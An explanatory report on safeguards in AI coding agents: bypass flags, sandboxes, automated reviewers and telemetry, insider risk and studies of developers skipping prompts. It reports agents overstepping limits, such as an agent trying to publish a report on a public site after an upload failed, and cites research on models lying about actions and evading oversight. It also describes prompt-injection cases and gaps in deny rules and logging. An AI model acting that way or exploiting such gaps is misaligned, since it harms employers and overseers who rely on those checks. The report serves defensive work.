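# Insiders, disabled telemetry and permission bypass in AI coding agents

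## Coding agents, their safeguards and the insider

A coding agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out software work by calling tools such as a shell (the program where developers type commands), a file editor or a web client. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are examples. A developer can run either on an ordinary work laptop, where it executes commands, reads and changes files and uses the network with the developer's own access. Prompts ask the developer before the agent acts, and telemetry records what it does. People inside an organisation can sometimes turn off either safeguard, to save time or to hide something. What their employer can find out afterwards depends on which safeguard was off and what else was running.

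### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, runs its tool calls and applies permissions, sandboxing and logging. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it all to the model as text. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the text and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model replies with a message for the user, which ends the turn. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

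Suppose Nora is a developer at a firm that keeps its code in a private repository and its customers' details in a database. She types: "The nightly customer report leaves out some accounts. Find out why and fix it." The agent searches the repository, reads the script that builds the report, queries the database to see which accounts are missing, edits the script and runs it again. Nora's request didn't mention a database query. The model chose that step, and most of the others, based on what earlier steps had turned up.

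The query worked because the agent used Nora's password. Agents of this kind usually have no account of their own. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* likewise describes coding agents as running with the same permissions and entitlements as the user, on machines that often hold access tokens, login keys and valuable source code. Nora's laptop has a key that lets her publish to the repository, a file with the database password, and a browser already logged in to the firm's cloud services. She has all of these for her job, and the agent can use any it can reach.

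The loop also has a weakness, because whatever a tool returns becomes part of the text the model works from next. A sentence in a web page or a code comment can therefore steer the agent much as a sentence from Nora can. When an attacker plants instructions where an agent is likely to read them, it is called prompt injection, which NVIDIA treats as the main threat to these tools.

### Asking, containing, recording

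Permission prompts, sandboxes and telemetry do different jobs. With a permission prompt, the harness stops and requests the user's approval before an action runs. With a sandbox, the operating system limits which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach, regardless of what anyone has approved. Telemetry records activity but doesn't block it.

Suppose Nora's agent proposes to send a file of customer rows to an outside web address during the report job. If permission prompts are on, Nora sees a prompt and can refuse. A strict sandbox blocks the connection even if she approves it. With only telemetry, the file still goes out, and the security team can only find out afterwards.

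OpenAI (2026) describes its internal deployment of Codex, which has all three. Administrators allow only sandboxed modes, and users cannot override that. A network policy lets Codex contact expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex sends events such as user requests, approval decisions and tool results to a log store, using OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data. An event stream sent to the employer like this is an organisation export. It is separate from vendor telemetry, the usage and error data that a tool sends to its maker.

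Asking is the weakest of the three against an insider because the person who answers the prompt is the person under suspicion. Prompts protect Nora from her agent but do little to protect the firm from her. They also become less effective with honest users, since people who must approve one action after another start approving without reading, a habit NVIDIA warns of. Vendors have responded by sending many of these requests to an automated reviewer, a second model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic says that recent versions of Claude Code use such a reviewer by default in terminal sessions. It can catch many actions that a tired user would approve. But OpenAI's reviewer may approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough, which is sensible for an honest developer but does not stop a dishonest one.

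Containment does not depend on anyone's good faith in the moment, provided the user cannot loosen it, but it does depend on where the boundary is. The harness can inspect a command before launching it, but cannot see or control any further programs that the command starts. NVIDIA therefore wants the operating system to enforce the limits, so that they cover every process in the sandbox however it started. It also wants company-wide blocklists that a local user cannot override. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting outside services to an agent, have to enforce their own limits. Administrators can address this by approving such tools one by one or by running the whole environment inside the boundary.

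Recording matters most against an insider, because it can still work when the user has approved everything. OpenAI distinguishes between two kinds of record. Ordinary security logs mostly record what happened, such as a process starting, a file changing or a program trying to open a connection. The agent's own logs help explain why, because they contain the original request and the steps that followed from it. When a security alert at OpenAI involves Codex, an AI triage tool reads those logs and passes its analysis to human reviewers, who separate expected behaviour and honest mistakes from cases that need escalation.

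The three jobs overlap a little. Users' answers to prompts and blocked connections are both worth logging, so a firm that drops its prompts or its network limits also loses part of its record. Turning off the export doesn't affect the other two jobs. Nora's prompts would still appear, her sandbox would still enforce its limits, and she would notice no difference in her work.

### Insiders, and whose action it was

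In ordinary security usage, an insider is someone with legitimate access. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), extends the term to anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. The threat is that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. The harm may be malicious, but CISA also lists negligence, where someone knows the policy and ignores it, and accidents, such as sending a document to a mistyped address.

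Practitioners tend to sort incidents slightly differently. A security chief at the identity-software company SailPoint, quoted in Security Magazine, lists malicious individuals, negligent users making honest mistakes, and outside attackers who have taken over a legitimate account. The malicious case is Nora copying the customer table to take to a competitor. The negligent case is Nora saving an hour by pasting customer rows into an AI service that the firm has not approved. In the stolen-account case, an outsider uses Nora's login while she is asleep, so every log shows her name even though the attacker is not an insider.

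Senior officials can be careless too. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that CISA's own acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT, under a temporary exception to the rules. Research cited by CISA and reported in Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) put the average annual cost of insider incidents at $17.4 million in 2024, up from $16.2 million the year before, with an average of 81 days to contain one. These figures cover insider incidents of every kind, with no separate number for agents. Given the 81-day average, agent logs that are deleted after a month will often be gone before the investigation ends.

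Agents make the malicious, careless and stolen-account cases harder to tell apart. Suppose a database log shows that Nora's account read 40,000 customer rows at 14:05. Before coding agents, the main question was whether Nora or a thief had typed the query. Now an agent may also have run it. Nora may have asked the agent for the rows, or she may have asked only for a working report and the agent queried the rows to produce it. An instruction planted in a file that the agent read may also have triggered the query. The log entry is the same in every case, because the database checks the password but cannot check who or what prompted the query.

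The SailPoint executive, whom SecureWorld also quotes, calls it "incredibly difficult to decipher" whether legitimate credentials conceal malice, a mistake or a hijacked account. SailPoint sells identity software, but government agencies without that commercial interest agree. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, warns that when an attacker misuses a trusted agent, the resulting audit logs look legitimate and delay detection. It adds that the same prompt can lead an agent to different actions on different occasions, a difficulty that investigators of human insiders do not face. Entering Nora's request again therefore cannot settle what happened at 14:05.

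In one scenario from the joint guidance, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and, in the same sentence, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, although the insider had no right to delete logs. Nora's agent, by contrast, has exactly the access she has, so it gives her no new power over the database. It does give her an excuse, since she can blame the agent whether or not it was responsible, and sometimes it will be.

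Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that an AI agent should itself count as an insider, at least in government and other high-stakes settings. They reason that an insider has authorised access and takes actions that can do damage, intentionally or not, and that an AI model can meet both conditions. Most of the official frameworks they reviewed refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the model falls outside the programmes meant to catch such harm. They cite experiments in which models lied about their actions or tried to escape oversight, but concede that behaviour in adversarial tests need not carry over to ordinary use. They also call models "functionally indistinguishable" from human insiders, which seems too strong for Nora's case, since nobody can interview an agent about its motives, dismiss it or prosecute it. Even without that claim,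 their call for continuous monitoring of what the model does with its access is sound.

CISA's September 2026 revision of its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide added material on AI, but press accounts of that material differ. Security Today reports warnings about insiders who expose data through unapproved AI systems. SecureWorld and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* say the material covers only AI that people use to manipulate or deceive. None of the three says that the guide treats an AI agent itself as an insider.

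The more direct remedy is to stop agents from acting under their users' identities. The joint guidance recommends giving each agent a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys, so that the database log would show Nora's agent acting for Nora, rather than just Nora. Standards for doing this are unfinished. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, asks the public the central questions of how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation and how to make its logs tamper-proof. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session that November, reports more than 600 formal responses. Even a perfect agent identity would leave part of the problem unsolved, because it would distinguish the agent's queries from Nora's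 without showing what she had asked the agent to do.

### Exfiltration and the unaudited path

Exfiltration is moving data out of the organisation without authorisation. NIST's definition, quoted in OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), sets the boundary at a single system: "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". Under that definition, Nora's agent might exfiltrate customer rows merely by copying them from the database to her laptop. For a firm whose developers move data between internal systems all day, the organisation's boundary is more useful. Authorisation separates exfiltration from ordinary work, since an upload to the firm's approved storage provider and an upload to Nora's private account with the same provider can look almost identical on the network. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, code-hosting and cloud-storage services can hide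 unauthorised transfers because computers inside the firm already communicate with them. The remedy is to restrict both the services the firm's machines may use and the accounts they may use on them.

An unaudited path is a way for data to leave without an independent record linking the transfer to a person and an instruction. An independent record is a log from a system that the user under scrutiny cannot change. Whether a path is audited depends on these records, not on whether anyone has used it to steal data.

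Most of this predates AI. STIGViewer's *Content of Audit Records*, which reproduces NIST's catalogue of security controls, lists what an audit record may need, including the time, the source and destination addresses, the user or process, and the files involved. A companion control, in Open Security Architecture's *AU-10 Non-repudiation*, calls for irrefutable evidence that an individual, "or process acting on behalf of an individual", performed an action. That was enough for conventional software, because a program did roughly what its user told it to do. But proof that an agent acting for Nora made the upload doesn't show that she wanted it, so the record must also include the instruction, meaning what the user asked for or approved. If the record shows that Nora asked only for a repaired report and that a planted comment in a file set off the upload, the path is audited, and the record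 may clear her.

Three uploads of the same customer file show where the definition bites.

**The logged upload.** Nora's agent uploads the file to an outside storage service. The firm's managed settings, which she cannot override, send her agent's events, including the text of her requests, to a log store she cannot edit. An investigator can read the request, the command and the time under her name. The upload is audited even if Nora was stealing the file, but stopping her would have required containment.

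**Nora's upload is logged only on her laptop.** Anthropic explains that Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file in the user's home folder. That file may well be the fullest record of the session, and it includes both the instruction and the transfer. But Nora can edit it, so it is not enough on its own to clear or convict her, and the path is therefore unaudited. Copying events to the firm's store as they happen closes the gap.

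The firm's network sensor logs 40 megabytes leaving Nora's laptop for the storage service at 14:10. She cannot tamper with that log, and it satisfies much of NIST's list. But it does not record who or what requested the transfer, so this path is unaudited too. The firm still knows that data left, from which machine and to where, and can start containing the damage that afternoon.

For years security teams have confronted employees with records of a machine, a login and a destination, and these were often enough because a person had to make the transfer. Once an agent can make it on its own initiative or a stranger's, a team that knows Nora's laptop sent the data needs separate evidence that Nora sent it. If the laptop also sends its agent events to the firm's log store, an analyst can match them to the sensor's record by machine and time and read what Nora had asked for at 14:09.

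## What permission-bypass flags switch off

The harness either runs each tool call the model requests, refuses it, or asks the user. The permission mode decides most of these cases in advance, and a bypass flag is a launch option that makes the harness run nearly all calls without asking. Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot all have such a flag, nicknamed "YOLO mode", but the flags don't switch off the same things.

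### Claude Code's six modes

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes. From least autonomy to most, they are roughly these:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What happens to the rest |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Plan | Reading, plus exploratory commands that the automated reviewer approves | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Manual | Reading only | Claude Code asks |
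| Don't ask | Read-only commands, plus whatever existing rules allow | Claude Code refuses |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and simple file commands such as copy, move and delete, inside the project folder | Claude Code asks |
| Auto | Reading and project edits, plus anything else that the automated reviewer approves | The reviewer blocks it and the agent looks for another way |
| Bypass | Nearly everything | A few actions still prompt or fail |

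Like bypass mode, don't-ask mode never stops to ask for permission, but it refuses any action that nobody approved beforehand. Anthropic recommends it for scripts and automated test runs, where a list of approved commands determines what the agent can do. Plan mode normally blocks edits, but Claude Code doesn't enforce that block if the user launched the session with bypass mode available. The model still has instructions not to edit, but any edit it attempts will go through.

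New Claude Code sessions start in auto mode on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, and in manual mode on Enterprise plans and for customers who pay through an API key. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Enterprise administrators will get an email before their default changes.

Users and administrators can also write rules for particular tools or commands, which apply in addition to the permission mode. A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule forces a prompt, and an allow rule lets the action through. Claude Code checks them in that order and stops at the first match. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* stresses that the harness, not the model, enforces the rules, so nobody can get around a rule by persuading the model.

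### What still holds in bypass mode

Deny rules block actions in every mode, including bypass. Explicit ask rules still produce a prompt. If Nora's employer has an ask rule for publishing code to the shared repository, she gets that prompt even in bypass mode. Connected services that the organisation has set to "ask" also produce a prompt, in sessions where that setting reaches Claude Code. Allow rules have no effect in bypass mode, since the actions they would allow already run without a prompt.

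Claude Code also asks for confirmation before deleting the root of the disk, any folder directly under it, the user's home folder, the working folder, or any of the working folder's parents. No allow rule can waive this prompt. Anthropic describes it as a guard against model error. It can stop an agent from wiping a laptop, but it doesn't apply to copying files or sending them elsewhere.

Besides the routine prompts, bypass mode switches off the protection that every other mode gives a short list of sensitive files: the repository's internal data, the scripts that run when a shell starts, and Claude Code's own configuration. In those other modes, a write to one of these files prompts the user, goes to the reviewer or fails. In bypass mode the write goes through, so an agent that has misunderstood its task or followed a planted instruction can change the user-level settings that govern later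 sessions. Settings that an administrator manages centrally take precedence over user-level ones.

The deny rules that still apply have limits. A rule against reading a file covers Claude Code's built-in file tools and the common shell commands it recognises, but Anthropic warns that it does not cover a script that opens the file itself. Rules that restrict a download command to certain web addresses are also unreliable, because there are many ways to write the same request. The remedy is the sandbox, because Claude Code adds its file rules to the sandbox's restrictions.

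Permission modes and the sandbox are separate in Claude Code, so bypass mode does not turn off a sandbox that someone has enabled. However, Claude Code can retry a command outside the sandbox, which normally requires approval. Anthropic documents a setting that blocks reads outside the working folders and also keeps this approval prompt in bypass mode. Without that setting, the bypass flag evidently removes the prompt too.

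A Claude Code user has to enable bypass mode at launch and cannot switch to it partway through an ordinary session. The first time, Claude Code shows a warning and asks the user to accept responsibility, and it never shows the warning again. On Linux and macOS, it will not start in bypass mode with administrator privileges except inside a recognised sandbox. A project's settings file cannot turn the mode on, so opening a stranger's repository cannot put a user into bypass mode.

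### Codex and Copilot

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls for Codex. The sandbox mode sets what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy sets when it must stop and ask. By default, commands can write only inside the project folder and cannot reach the network, and Codex asks when it needs to go beyond those limits. A user can set approvals to "never" and keep the sandbox. Codex then works within those limits without interrupting anyone, which is a reasonable way to run a long job overnight.

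Codex's `--yolo` flag, which OpenAI marks as not recommended, is short for `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`. It turns off both approval prompts and the sandbox, so commands can write wherever the user can and reach any address the laptop can reach. The sandbox also kept the repository's internal data and Codex's own settings folder read-only, so that protection is lost too. Web search switches from OpenAI's stored copies of pages to live ones, which gives an attacker's page a more direct route to the agent.

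GitHub Copilot's command-line agent has three separate options, which approve all tools, turn off the check on which folders the agent may use, and turn off the check on web addresses. The `--allow-all` flag, also spelled `--yolo`, combines them. The folder and address checks inspect the text of a command, and GitHub acknowledges that they can miss a path inside a complicated command or an address stored in a file. They don't confine the agent the way Codex's sandbox does. GitHub offers a separate sandbox and recommends considering it before using the allow-all options.

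Here too, deny rules take priority even when the user has chosen to allow everything, according to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*. Ask rules set by an administrator are stricter than ordinary prompts. Under GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, they require a fresh human approval each time, which neither bypass mode nor a saved approval can replace.

A policy that says "no YOLO mode" has different effects in different tools. In Codex, it keeps the default sandbox on. In Claude Code and Copilot, it mostly keeps the approval prompts, and a firm that also wants a sandbox has to turn one on.

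Developers can also lose most of their permission prompts without using a bypass flag. In Copilot, approving one deletion "for the rest of the session" approves every later use of the delete command in that session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had rules allowing any command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. It also describes a settings file that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with `--yolo`. An administrator who reviews only the launch flags will miss these approvals. Claude Code reduces the problem by letting a managed ask or deny rule override a user's allow rule.

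### One task in three modes

A slightly extended version of Nora's request is a fair test: "The nightly customer report leaves out some accounts. Find out why, fix it and push the fix." The agent has to search the code, read the script, query the database, edit the script, run it and push (publish) the result to the shared repository. This example assumes that she uses Claude Code and that the firm has written no rules covering these steps.

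In manual mode, Claude Code searches and reads without prompting her. The database query is a shell command, so Claude Code shows it to her and waits. After she approves, it asks again before the edit, before running the script, and once or twice more to record and push the change. She answers perhaps five prompts in all. Some prompts let her save her answer, so next week's job may need fewer approvals.

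In auto mode, Nora answers no permission prompts. Claude Code first sets aside any very broad allow rules she has saved, because they would let commands skip the reviewer. Reading and editing inside the project folder need no review. The query goes to the reviewer, which receives Nora's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results. Anthropic's default list allows an agent to use a project's stored credentials with the service they belong to, so the query should pass unless the firm has listed that database as a sensitive location. The reviewer also checks the test run. It allows pushes to the repository Nora is working in, but it checks their content. If the agent had saved a few hundred real customer rows as test data and included them, the reviewer should block the push until the agent removes them.

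In **bypass mode**, every step runs immediately, and neither a person nor software reviews the query or the push. The customer rows would go into the repository along with the fix unless the repository has its own checks. An ask rule for pushes would have restored a single prompt, at the step where data leaves the laptop.

If the agent makes no mistakes, all three modes produce the same fix and bypass mode is the quickest. That is a large part of its appeal, and it is why a developer can use it for months without seeing a reason to stop.

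### Whom the prompt protects

Now suppose Nora wants the customer table for herself. In manual mode, she tells the agent to copy it to her private storage account. The agent proposes the command, Claude Code prompts her for approval, and she approves it. The prompt has worked as designed, because its purpose is to make sure the agent does what its user wants.

If the harness refused the command, a malicious Nora could type it into another window, so bypass mode saves her only a keystroke. An employer therefore gains almost no protection against malicious staff by disabling it. Requiring a second person's approval would work, for example through a repository that accepts changes only after a colleague has reviewed them. So would a boundary that Nora cannot change. If the managed sandbox blocks her agent from her private storage account, for example, she has to try without the agent, and the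 firm's other network controls have to stop her.

The argument holds only if Nora wants the harm. If someone other than the person answering the prompt is behind the harmful action, the prompt protects the employer as well.

Carelessness is the most common such case. Anthropic describes an incident among its own staff in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped it. In manual mode, a prompt would have named the public site, which the user had never mentioned, and a user who read it would very probably have refused. Nobody meant any harm, and the firm and the user had the same interest. The prompt helps only if the user reads it, though, and users approve nearly every prompt they get. Prompts also cover only what the agent does, so none appears in any mode if Nora pastes customer rows into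 an unapproved website by hand.

Permission prompts are most clearly useful against hidden instructions. Suppose a comment in a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation". If the agent complies, in manual mode the upload waits for approval from Nora, who never asked for it. In bypass mode, the upload runs without her approval. Anthropic says that bypass mode offers no protection against prompt injection, although the model may still recognise the trick and refuse. Even in manual mode, Nora could miss the attack, because the prompt shows the command but not where the idea came from, and a long command can look like an ordinary part of the job. Trębacz and colleagues list users approving commands they don't fully understand as a risk of the ordinary prompting mode.

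How much permission prompts hinder someone using a stolen account depends on what they have stolen. A thief working at Nora's keyboard, or running an agent on another machine with her passwords, can approve the prompts just as a malicious Nora could. Claude Code's Remote Control feature makes this easier. It lets a user steer a session on her own computer from a browser or phone and approve its prompts there, and someone who can sign in to her Claude account could do the same. The app does not let them select auto or bypass mode, so they cannot turn the prompts off from there, but they can approve them. If Nora has left the session in bypass mode, there are no prompts to approve, and the app does not show that the session is in that mode. For Copilot, GitHub has a managed setting that limits remote control to clients authorised through the firm's single sign-on, which makes a stolen GitHub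 password much less useful.

The prompt does help if the thief has only Nora's repository login and uses it to plant an instruction where her agent will read it. The real Nora then answers the prompt, so the thief needs her to approve the action.

### Whether an automated reviewer changes the answer

The argument may also apply to an automated reviewer, even though the reviewer is not Nora. That depends on what the reviewer accepts as permission, and both vendors built theirs to give weight to what the user says.

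OpenAI's reviewer grades the risk of each action. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead where policy allows, and the reviewer denies critical-risk ones. For high-risk actions, its decision depends partly on whether the user authorized them, but a matching deny rule still blocks them.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the limits on that reliance. If the reviewer denies an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse again if policy doesn't let users authorise that class of action. An enterprise can replace part of the policy with its own text, which overrides whatever a user has written locally. A firm worried about people like the malicious Nora should use that text to name the transfers that no developer can authorise alone. It also has to keep the sandbox and interactive approvals on. Auto-review, which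 OpenAI calls "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", only examines requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and there are none to examine if approvals are set to "never".

Anthropic's reviewer interprets authorisation more narrowly. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not cover deleting a batch of them from the shared repository. The same account lists the four reasons Anthropic expects an agent to do something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake, hijacking through planted text, or goals of the model's own. The list does not include a hostile user. Anthropic also tested a reviewer that saw only the agent's actions and none of the user's messages. It let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things users had plainly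 asked for, so Anthropic restored the messages. That was sensible for honest users, but it gives a dishonest user some influence over the verdict.

Anthropic has since stopped leaving some decisions to the user. Its August 2026 announcement describes "hard denies", actions that the reviewer is designed never to approve, including sending code or secrets to outside destinations. Organisations can add their own. Several other default blocks on outgoing data lift when the user names the data and the recipient. Administrators can print the full list of rules with a built-in command, and they should check which kind covers their customer records.

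Even a hard deny restricts only the reviewer. Anthropic says that a user can still run the action by leaving auto mode or running the command personally, and neither is difficult for a malicious Nora. Anthropic also cautions that a developer's own exception can override an organisation's softer block rules. For actions that must never run, it recommends deny rules in managed settings, which apply before the reviewer and which the user cannot override, though these still stop only the agent. Having to leave auto mode is still useful, because it requires a deliberate step that an overeager agent would not have taken for her.

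### What bypass mode leaves in the log

Bypass mode removes the user's decision but does not by itself turn off logging. If the employer has switched on the organisation export, Claude Code still sends an event for each permission decision, even when no user was asked. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the possible values of the event's "source" field, which shows a user's approval when someone answers yes at a prompt and "config" when the permission mode allows the action. The "config" label also covers saved rules and the firm's own policy, so an analyst can see that nobody was asked but not which setting allowed the action.

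If Nora's agent uploads the customer file in manual mode, the record shows that someone using her session looked at the command and approved it. In bypass mode the record still includes the upload, but she can say that the agent did it unprompted, and the investigator has to go back to what she asked for. A prompt helps against a malicious user only by creating this record of approval, which is a reason to keep ask rules on the few actions that send data out, even though Nora will answer the prompts herself.

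Claude Code also logs an event with the old and new modes when the mode changes during a session. A session launched in bypass mode has no change to log, so the laptop's record of launch commands is a better place to look for it.

Bypass mode weakens one protection around the records. In auto mode, the reviewer blocks the agent from writing to Claude Code's session files, the transcripts it keeps on the laptop, and Anthropic's block rules also cover disabling logs. Bypass mode skips these checks, so the local transcript is easier to damage, by accident or on request. The agent cannot reach events that are already in the employer's log store. Separate settings turn logging off. In Copilot, for instance, the option that stops vendor telemetry is separate from `--yolo`, and GitHub notes that this option leaves an enterprise's OpenTelemetry export running.

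## How often developers bypass prompts, and what the prompts were catching

An employer that searches its launch records for bypass mode will probably find many sessions that used it. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in that mode. How much oversight this removes depends on whether people were reading the prompts, and the largest test so far suggests that few were.

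### How many developers skip the prompts

The 25% figure comes from Anthropic's usage data, so it doesn't rely on people's memory of what they did. But it counts sessions, and a few heavy users could account for many of them. It also mixes company staff with hobbyists, and work laptops with disposable test machines. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that nobody should skip permissions outside an isolated environment, and some of those sessions presumably ran in one.

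Saved approvals give some other users almost as much freedom as bypass mode. By June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear from the wording whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This combined figure is unhelpful because clicking "don't ask again" for one test command is a much smaller step than starting a session with no prompts.

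According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users use full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, and that the share rises as they use the tool more. A firm's most experienced users of coding agents may therefore be among the most likely to skip prompts.

The best-known outside figure comes from UpGuard (2026), a security company that collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. Each file lists what a user lets the agent do in one project without asking. In 22.2% of the files the agent could delete files without restriction, and in 19.7% it could push code to a shared repository. Only 1.1% contained any deny rule. UpGuard's February press release reported the deletion figure as "1 in 5 developers", although it is a share of files.

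The data don't support that wording. UpGuard counted files, and one developer can leave a file in each of several projects. UpGuard also points out that developers normally keep these files out of shared repositories, so the sample consists of people who published something that most others keep on their laptops. Many of them were presumably working on hobby or teaching projects, where deleting a folder does little harm. An employee's settings are usually in a private repository or on a work machine that UpGuard could not see, and the employer's managed settings may override them. Employees could be stricter or laxer than this sample.

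UpGuard's press release also groups these rules under "YOLO Mode", although permission to delete files is much narrower than bypass mode. UpGuard sells a service for finding risky settings, but its figures are still a useful check from outside Anthropic, and they also show that broad permissions are common.

### Why they skip them

Two research groups asked developers directly in 2026. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

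Developers had mundane reasons for skipping the prompts. One interviewee, who sometimes goes straight to bypassing permissions, complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described reading nothing when a delivery was due in three hours. This is usually called approval fatigue. Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers not to treat a series of approvals as a preference, since it may only reflect tiredness or a deadline. Still, 76.6% of developers said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

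*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 on how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. For at least one kind, 64% said they often did. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for reaching the internet or outside services, at 36%. These connections matter to employers because data leaves through them. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

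Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved requests without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers may watch the agent's output and interrupt when something goes wrong instead of studying each request, and 57% of the sample said they work that way. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that awareness makes people careless.

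Both studies rely on self-reports, and neither drew a representative sample. The researchers found participants through professional contacts, social media and, for the 203-person survey, a paid panel. Wu and colleagues discarded 251 responses from their community channel because they were completed suspiciously fast, and some of those may have been honest. Their survey did not ask about saved allow rules. Approving a familiar, low-risk command without reading it can also be sensible.

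Even so, the two studies and Anthropic's usage data make bypass mode weak evidence of bad intent. Suppose the launch record shows that Nora started her session in bypass mode on the afternoon the customer file left the firm. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start that way, and she probably had the same mundane reasons. Having attended a briefing on agent incidents would not count against her. Hurried employees far outnumber malicious ones, so an alert on the flag alone will mostly find hurried ones. What she asked the agent to do is much better evidence. A firm can still forbid bypass mode because of mistakes and planted instructions, and treat its use as a breach of policy.

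### What people catch when a prompt does appear

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which had earlier reported 93%. This is weak evidence that users aren't reading the prompts, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless and a careful reader would also approve nearly all of it. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but users often reject a plan just to steer the work. Testing whether users read the prompts requires planting a command they should refuse.

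Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

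The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that the reviewer let through. It follows that both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. Adding one of these testers as a second check after the reviewer would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline compares different people, and those with longer sessions may have differed from the start. The decline still fits what Salerno and colleagues heard in interviews.

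The result deserves some suspicion because Anthropic was testing its own reviewer, which it had just decided to make the default. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and a developer whose own production database was in danger might look harder. Clearly dangerous commands are also the easiest for a reviewer to recognise. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, usually because it took the user's words as consent to more than the user meant. The August results also don't show how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions, although the earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. All this doesn't seem enough to explain so wide a gap, but 13.6% is best read as the catch rate of people clicking through work that was not theirs.

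Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rates across all sessions will be different. Users also chose their own mode, and people who choose manual mode may be doing riskier work. Anthropic published no matching figure for bypass sessions, the comparison an employer would most want.

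An experiment unconnected to Anthropic suggests that cutting the number of prompts is not enough to prevent overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions in one of three ways: approving everything themselves, letting a model handle routine actions, or writing standing rules in advance. The model allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Salerno and colleagues report that, across all 113 participants, standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of the overreach when asked. Participants who could write rules mostly chose "ask", which handed the decision back to the prompt. This is a further reason to use deny rules rather than ask rules for actions that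 must never run.

### What the text of a command leaves out

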